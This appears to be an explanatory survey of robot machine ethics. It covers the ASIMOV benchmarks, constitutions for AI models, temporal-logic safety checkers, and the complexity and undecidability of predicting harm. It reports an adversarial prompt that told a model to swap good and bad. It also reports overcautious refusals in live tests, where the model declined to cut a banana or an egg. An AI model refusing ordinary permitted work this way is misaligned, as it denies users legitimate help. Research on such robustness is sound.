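- **Images.** They took frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it. The first model then wrote instructions for the altered scene, some desirable and some not. The researchers also photographed scenes themselves in which only the image settles the answer, as with "place finger under this".
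- **Injury reports.** A model read emergency-room records from about 100 hospitals in the United States and imagined the situation before each injury, with actions that would make it more or less likely.
- **Dilemmas.** Models produced ethical problems, some of them recalled from science fiction.

People labelled 1,140 of the test instructions as desirable or undesirable. A model's alignment score is the percentage of its verdicts that match these labels. In a second, "adversary" condition, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times.

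| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten automatic amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The generated rules came from the image exercise, in which the model also wrote a rule against each undesirable action. A model amended rules by looking for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer and then revising the rule. For instance, the First Law seems to forbid surgery because surgeons cut people, so it was amended to require the robot to minimize harm. Amendments improved many constitutions but lowered the score of Asimov's laws.

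The normal scores are weak evidence that the rules themselves help. Without a constitution, the model had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage. On the injury reports, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent. That part has 163 human labels, so these differences amount to two to four answers. Given only the words "Do no harm", the model scored 86.3 per cent on the whole benchmark, more than with Asimov's laws. Those words do not define harm, so the model evidently relied on what it had learned in training.

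The adversary condition shows more clearly what a constitution contributes. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" needs no judgment about good and bad, so the model can still apply it after the swap. Longer and more specific constitutions therefore performed better. But the best one is about 300,000 characters long, and few people would review it properly. A constitution of 32 rules and 12,545 characters came close, with an average of 82.3 per cent.

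In live tests over a video call, the model correctly allowed a user to cut a banana and refused to let the knife near a hand. On another occasion it refused to cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items, and it refused to cut an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers consider the banana refusal a failure of common sense and the egg refusal a moral question on which people disagree.

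A constitution does not solve Briggs's problem either. A robot told to deliver the cake on its back cannot know from text alone that the cake is a bomb. Sermanet and colleagues excluded such cases from their tests of resistance to manipulation, because no constitution can help when the robot has no trustworthy evidence.

### Newer versions of the benchmark

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first benchmark with ASIMOV-2.0, which tests knowledge of danger separately from the ability to see it. Given a written scene, the best models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of cases on average. When they had to recognize risks in short videos, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5.

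Another part of the test tells the model one of the robot's physical limits in plain language, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asks it to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. A response counts as a violation if any point falls on a forbidden object. Violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent. These rules contain no contested moral terms. The models could read them without difficulty but often failed to judge from a picture how heavy an object is or how a gripper would hold it.

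The researchers trained a robotics model on 200 further examples, which taught it to list every object and check each against the rule before answering, and then penalized it for violations. This training helped, and the model broke the rules less often than any of the others. The researchers do not show that the improvement carries over from pointing at pictures to moving real objects.

A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 with Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests a model that supervises a robot by calling other programs to move it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the benchmark measures whether the supervisor refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Briggs's later robots could not ask for help when uncertain. Google DeepMind claims in *Introducing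 Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) that its new supervising model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.

### What guarantee is lost

A proof does not show that its premises are true, and the social agent in the cube experiment still broke the law in more than a third of its runs. A designer who switches to a learned model therefore gives up less assurance than the word "proof" suggests.

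Overseers can search a formal code for contradictions and untested consequences, but they can check a constitution in English only by asking the model about more cases. Sermanet and colleagues note that their assembled constitutions may contain conflicting rules and leave detecting them to future work. The model gives a reason and cites a rule for each verdict, which helps a human reviewer. But it also cited a rule when it refused to cut the banana, and there is no mechanical test of whether such a reason supports the verdict. The alignment score of 87.7 per cent describes the model's answers to one set of questions and puts no upper bound on its errors in a new building.

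Developers do not claim such a guarantee. Sermanet and colleagues state that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require a guarantee. The model card for the supervising model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical use in settings such as healthcare, which would rule out the intensive-care robots of the 2006 example. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature for detecting people who enter a robot's working area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, says that ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves but does not certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

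Some systems combine the two approaches. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SAFE-SMART, which translates safety requirements from plain language into temporal logic and checks them against a record of the robot's movements. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists Safety Chip, which checks each action that a language model proposes against temporal rules, blocks violations and prompts the model for another action. People can review the formula once, and a program then applies it the same way every time.

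Such checks also find dangers that success rates don't show. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that one benchmark used temporal-logic rules to check simulated robots on tabletop tasks. The robots completed more than 90 per cent of the tasks, but the benchmark found them unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. In a simulator, however, the checker has the exact position of every object. On a real robot, it would depend on cameras and learned perception, so a formula about keeping clear of people would be no more reliable than the program that detects them.

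## The cost of predicting harm

A warehouse robot with perfect sensors and an exact rule would still have to predict the consequences of its actions. The amount of computation needed depends on the question the robot has to answer.

| Question | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Does this action break this constraint? | A few comparisons |
| Is this finished plan acceptable? | Anything from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete |
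| Is there a safe plan? | PSPACE-complete, and undecidable in richer languages |
| Will this program ever do harm? | Undecidable |

A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. These classifications are based on the hardest cases of each problem, so a program may still solve everyday cases quickly.

### Checking an action and finding a plan

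The first question takes little computation to answer because the O(ec) violation test only compares one action's effects with one constraint. The planner has to search separately for a way to reach the point where the agent can take that action, and Weld and Etzioni note that safe planning is still a standard planning problem.

Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the model lists every relevant fact, as in the disk example.

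Planning is difficult partly because the shortest plan can be extremely long. Fifty fluents can work like the digits of an odometer, so the agent has to pass through all 2⁵⁰ states before it reaches the goal. No planner could store such a plan, but it can use little memory to find out whether one exists. It picks a possible halfway state, checks whether the agent can get there in half the steps and from there to the goal in the other half, and then splits each half again. For 2⁵⁰ steps, it has to store only about 50 halfway states at a time. But it may have to try every state as the halfway point at every level, which takes an astronomical amount of time.

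Bylander also shows that planning actions can simulate a computer with limited memory, using one action for each step the computer might take at each memory location. A planner that always answered quickly could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Computer scientists generally assume this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

Planning is easy if each action has only one precondition and the number of facts in the goal is limited. The disk example meets this restriction until the backup rule is added. Under the rule, the agent may delete paper.tex only if the document is both on disk and on tape, so the action has two preconditions as well as two effects. Bylander proves that planning with actions of this size is PSPACE-complete, even if no precondition is negative. Planning for a disk with one document is still trivial, but fast planning is no longer guaranteed for every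 problem of this form.

General laws, which Weld and Etzioni excluded from the model, also increase the computation required. Bylander finds that with laws of the form "if A and B, then C", planning is PSPACE-complete even when actions have no preconditions and only one direct effect each.

This classification still has a gap at its simple end, where each action has one precondition and one effect. Planning with such actions is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, the class of questions for which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", but nobody knows whether it belongs to NP. It would if every solvable problem of this kind had a reasonably short plan, because the plan would be the evidence. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) explore this by running a logic solver on small cases and translating the problem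 into other formalisms.

Planning can also be undecidable. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, determined when this happens, which settled a question that Chapman had left open in 1987. According to Bylander, they showed that planning is undecidable only if the number of objects is unlimited. A softbot's model allows unlimited objects if each copy command can create a file with a new name and nothing limits the number of files. The files can then serve as unlimited memory for a simulated computer. Fixing the list of objects makes planning decidable, but the memory it needs can still grow exponentially.

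Bylander calls these results discouraging for general-purpose planners. He deliberately leaves aside heuristic methods, which solve most but not all problems of a given kind and can work well in practice. In the 2026 tests of minimal disruption, for instance, a standard planner found an optimal plan for about half of the benchmark tasks. For the other half, a user would not learn whether a safe plan exists.

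### Facts the agent does not know

So far the agent has known the initial state. Suppose instead that the disk holds ten documents and the agent does not know which are already on tape. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible initial states, and a plan is certain to be safe only if it is safe when started from every one of them. If each of ten copy commands may also fail, each initial state has 1,024 outcomes, which makes 1,048,576 cases. Each further document, with its own copy command, multiplies the total by four.

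If the documents do not affect one another, the agent can avoid this multiplication by checking the four cases for each document separately, 40 in all. This shortcut fails if the tape has room for only six documents, because whether one copy fits then depends on how many others are on it.

In *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, Haslum and Jonsson (1999) analyse the general problem of deciding whether a single sequence of actions, carried out without any checking along the way, can reach the goal whatever the hidden facts are and however uncertain actions turn out. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

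The planner now has to keep track of the set of states the agent might be in. Three fluents give 8 states but 256 sets of states. Ten fluents give 1,024 states, and the number of sets has 309 digits. Haslum and Jonsson prove that if a plan exists, there is one with no more steps than there are sets, because whenever a plan returns to the same set, the steps in between can be removed.

They also find that the problem is only PSPACE-complete, as it is with full information, if every fact is either known or independent of all the others and the actions keep it that way. The ten documents on a roomy tape are an example.

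Limiting the length of the plan also makes planning easier. In *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001) study a language in which every goal includes the number of steps allowed. Finding a plan that works from every possible initial state is NEXPTIME-complete in this language, so a program that guessed the right plan could confirm it in exponential time, which is still far too slow for large problems.

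The agent can often reduce its uncertainty about the initial state by looking. Listing the contents of the tape, for example, would reduce the 1,024 possible initial states to one. Eiter and colleagues point out that looking requires a suitable sensing action and a working sensor, so some facts may stay hidden.

### Judging a finished plan

Checking a finished plan against dont-disturb constraints takes little computation when the agent knows the initial state and every action has a predictable result. The checker simulates the plan and tests each state it passes through, which is three states for the plan "copy, delete". In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel formalized six other ethical principles and found that several take much more computation to check. A journal version, *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans*, appeared in 2020.

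Their model gives each action and each fact a utility, which is negative if the action or fact is bad. It also includes events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. The principles permit a plan under these conditions:

- **Deontological:** no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- **Do no harm:** any bad fact in the final state would still be there no matter which of the plan's actions the agent left out.
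- **Do no instrumental harm:** no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal. A fact is a means if removing it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would leave part of the goal unachieved.
- **Double effect:** the plan satisfies the deontological principle and the ban on instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the total utility of its final state is positive.
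- **Utilitarian:** no reachable state has a higher total utility than the plan's final state.
- **Asimovian:** for each bad fact in the final state, no other plan would have avoided it.

The table applies them to the two trolley problems from the tests of double effect, with five people in danger instead of two.

| Principle | What the checker examines | Complexity | Pull the lever | Push the man |
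|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Each action once | Polynomial time | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | The plan with any of its actions left out | co-NP-complete | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | The plan with any of its harmful effects removed | co-NP-complete | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | The same, plus some quick tests | co-NP-complete | Permitted | Forbidden |
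| Utilitarian | Every reachable state | PSPACE-complete | Permitted | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Every possible plan | PSPACE-complete | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check evidence for a "no" answer. If a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle, a critic can name the actions the agent should have left out, and anyone can rerun the plan without them to check whether the harm still occurs. No one knows of equally short evidence that would show, in every case, that a harm was unavoidable.

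To find out whether a robot could have avoided a harm by leaving out some of its planned actions, a checker may have to try every combination of them. Leaving out one action at a time can miss a harm that the robot could have avoided. If a robot parks a cart in front of a fire exit and then stacks a pallet there, leaving out only one of these actions still leaves the exit blocked, so the checker has to leave out both to find that the robot could have kept the exit clear. Leaving out every action at once can also miss an effect. If a plan presses a light switch twice, the light ends in the same state when both presses are left out, but not when only one is. A plan of 10 actions has 1,024 combinations. At a billion combinations a second, checking a plan of 50 actions would take 13 days, and a plan of 60 would take about 37 years.

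Lindner and colleagues show that any method that is fast in every case, even one that skips most combinations, could also quickly solve a large family of logic puzzles. Solving one of these puzzles means choosing "true" or "false" for each of many variables so that a list of conditions holds. For each puzzle, they build a plan with one action per variable. Keeping the action makes the variable true, and omitting it makes it false. Later actions check the conditions, and the agent can avoid the harm only if some choice of values satisfies them all.

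Under the utilitarian principle, judging even a one-action plan is as hard as planning. The proof adds two facts worth 1 each to an arbitrary planning problem and makes everything else worth 0. One new action is always possible and makes the first fact true. Another makes the second fact true but is possible only once the original goal holds. A plan that takes just the first action ends with a total of 1. The principle permits this plan only if the agent can't reach a total of 2, which means the original problem has no solution.

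Under the Asimovian principle, even the empty plan is hard to judge. If a shelf falls on Ann while the robot does nothing, the checker has to determine whether any sequence of actions would have saved her. Under dont-disturb constraints, doing nothing always complies, so the agent doesn't need to compute anything to check it.

The Asimovian principle also gives no guidance in conflicts, because it applies to each harm separately. If shelves are falling on Ann and Bob and the robot can save only one of them, the principle forbids either rescue, because the robot could have saved the other person instead. It also forbids doing nothing. The principle likewise forbids every option in the trolley problems.

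The deontological principle takes little computation to apply because someone has already judged each action. But "delete" has the same utility whether or not a copy exists, so if copying is neutral, the plan "copy, delete" gets the same verdict as deletion alone.

Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle takes more computation to check, but it forbids some plans that the published definition of dont-disturb allows. For example, an agent may not make Gore's readable .plan file private and then readable again, because the file would have stayed private if the agent had left out the last action. The stricter form of dont-disturb, which compares each state with the one before, also forbids this and requires only a simulation. This form is also stricter about temporary harm, because the do-no-harm principle applies only to the final state. The principle therefore permits harm that the agent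 later repairs, unless the modeller adds a fact that records the harm permanently.

### Predicting what a program will do

A planner has a list of each action's effects, but an agent deciding whether to run another program may have only that program's code. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that in some such cases no computer can reliably recognize the right choice, even with all the relevant information.

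In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. The software might contain a hidden trigger that sends a trolley onto a closed track where people are working. She hands over the complete code and promises that the program always finishes quickly. A robot must detain her if the software is malicious. Otherwise, it must eventually release her and let her install the software.

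The argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If some algorithm H could, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "yes", D runs forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops only if H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

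Englert and colleagues turn any halting question into a question about a switch. Let B be a program and y its input.

1. Write switch software that, on receiving a signal of n bits, runs B on y for n steps.
2. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the trolley to the closed track.
3. Otherwise, it leaves the switch in a safe position and finishes.

This software always finishes, in time proportional to the length of the signal, so the engineer has kept her promise. It does harm for some signal exactly when program B stops on input y, because a long enough signal gives B time to stop. If the robot could always tell harmful switch software from harmless software, it could solve the halting problem. For some programs, therefore, it must give a wrong answer or no answer at all.

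The proof shows that no single checker works for every program, but the robot may still be able to verify a particular one. For instance, if the code contains no instruction that could select the closed track, the robot can confirm this by reading it. The proof also assumes that signals can be of any length. If the switch accepts at most 40 bits, there are about 2.2 trillion possible signals, and a computer could in principle test them all. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the hard cases may be rare and artificial. They add that "most programs" is hard to define, because the proportion depends on how one encodes the programs.

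A robot that tests longer and longer signals will eventually detect any harmful program, but it can never confirm by testing alone that a program is harmless.

A cautious robot could refuse to install any software that it cannot prove harmless. Englert and colleagues count this as a failure because their definition of moral behaviour requires the robot to release an innocent engineer and install her software. But the robot could release her and keep the old lever instead of installing her software. This policy would keep out every malicious program, but it would also reject some harmless ones. Any policy that keeps out every malicious program must do so, because accepting all the harmless programs and no others would require solving the halting problem.

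Refusal has worse consequences in the military version. Drones land on vehicles in a convoy and inspect the autopilot software, with orders to use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. A drone that holds its fire because it cannot decide whether the software is malicious may allow a crash that kills hundreds of people.

Englert and colleagues want to ban autonomous weapons. For intelligent machines in general, they recommend that regulators require the producer to supply a specification, the software and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Finding the proof is the hard part, and the engineer is best placed to do it because she presumably knows why her program is safe. Checking the completed proof is routine. The proof protects the workers only if the specification covers the closed track.

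They also worry that a government might excuse a war crime by a machine as "provably unavoidable". The theorem would not support that excuse, because it shows that every checker fails on some programs, but not that this failure was one of those cases. The government could also have declined to deploy software that nobody had verified.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) holds that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation and in the time available. It argues from the halting problem that nobody can be certain a machine with learned ethical rules will always do so. A designer can guarantee that the machine acts in time by adding a timer and a default action, but the paper doesn't count falling back on an earlier decision as acting morally. That standard would also exclude a surgeon who follows a protocol because she has no time to think.

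Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, surveys problems from three ethical traditions and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This conclusion applies only to perfect machines. In the trade-off he describes, an agent that cannot find the best option in time has to accept one that is good enough, as Weld and Etzioni's agent does.

### When no proof arrives in time

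A robot that acts only on what it can prove faces similar difficulties. Because Horty's stit logic is decidable, a prover designed for it can always finish eventually, either by finding a proof or by showing that none exists. Bringsjord and colleagues expected real ethical codes to need combinations of logics, and they would translate these combinations into first-order logic. In their translation, "ought to see to it that" becomes a function, and a special predicate marks which formulas are theorems.

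The translation makes it possible to use fast, well-tested provers, but they may never stop. In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but no algorithm can always tell when none exists. If an action is not permissible, the prover may search forever for a proof that it is.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that speed is a problem but are optimistic. They estimate that an ethical code, the general truths and the description of the workplace would together contain at most four million formulas, and they say that provers in 2006 could already reason over about that many fast enough.

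The number of formulas does not reliably predict how long a proof takes. Four million formulas form about 8 trillion pairs, but a prover that looks up one relevant rule can ignore nearly all of them. A question that needs a long chain of steps may be slow even with a few dozen formulas, as the logic puzzles above show. The form of the logic matters more. Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) is much faster than the stit logics, but it lacks the reasoning about choices and guarantees that makes them useful.

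Suppose the warehouse robot has two seconds to decide whether it may drive down an aisle, and the prover finds no proof in that time. A proof may not exist, or the prover may have needed more time. Under the rule, the robot does not drive in either case, which is a sensible precaution. But it should not record the action as forbidden, and it should tell its overseers whether no proof exists or the prover ran out of time, if it knows. The same applies to a planner that refuses because it found no safe plan within its time limit, since one may still exist.

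The rule also assumes that the robot is permitted to stop, which can be false if the robot is already moving or if, as in the intensive care example, a patient depends on it. A designer can deal with some of these cases in advance. For example, the robot could enter an aisle only if it already had a proof that braking is permitted at every point along the way. If a later proof was not ready in time, the robot would brake, and the only consequence would be a delay.

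Braking does not protect Ann when a shelf is about to fall on her. If the code includes a duty to rescue her, the robot would need a proof that it may stand still, and that proof may be as hard to find as a proof that it may act. The designer has to choose what the robot does when it finds neither proof. The robot could attempt the rescue unless it has a proof that doing so is forbidden. This would reverse the original rule for this kind of emergency, and some attempts would do harm.
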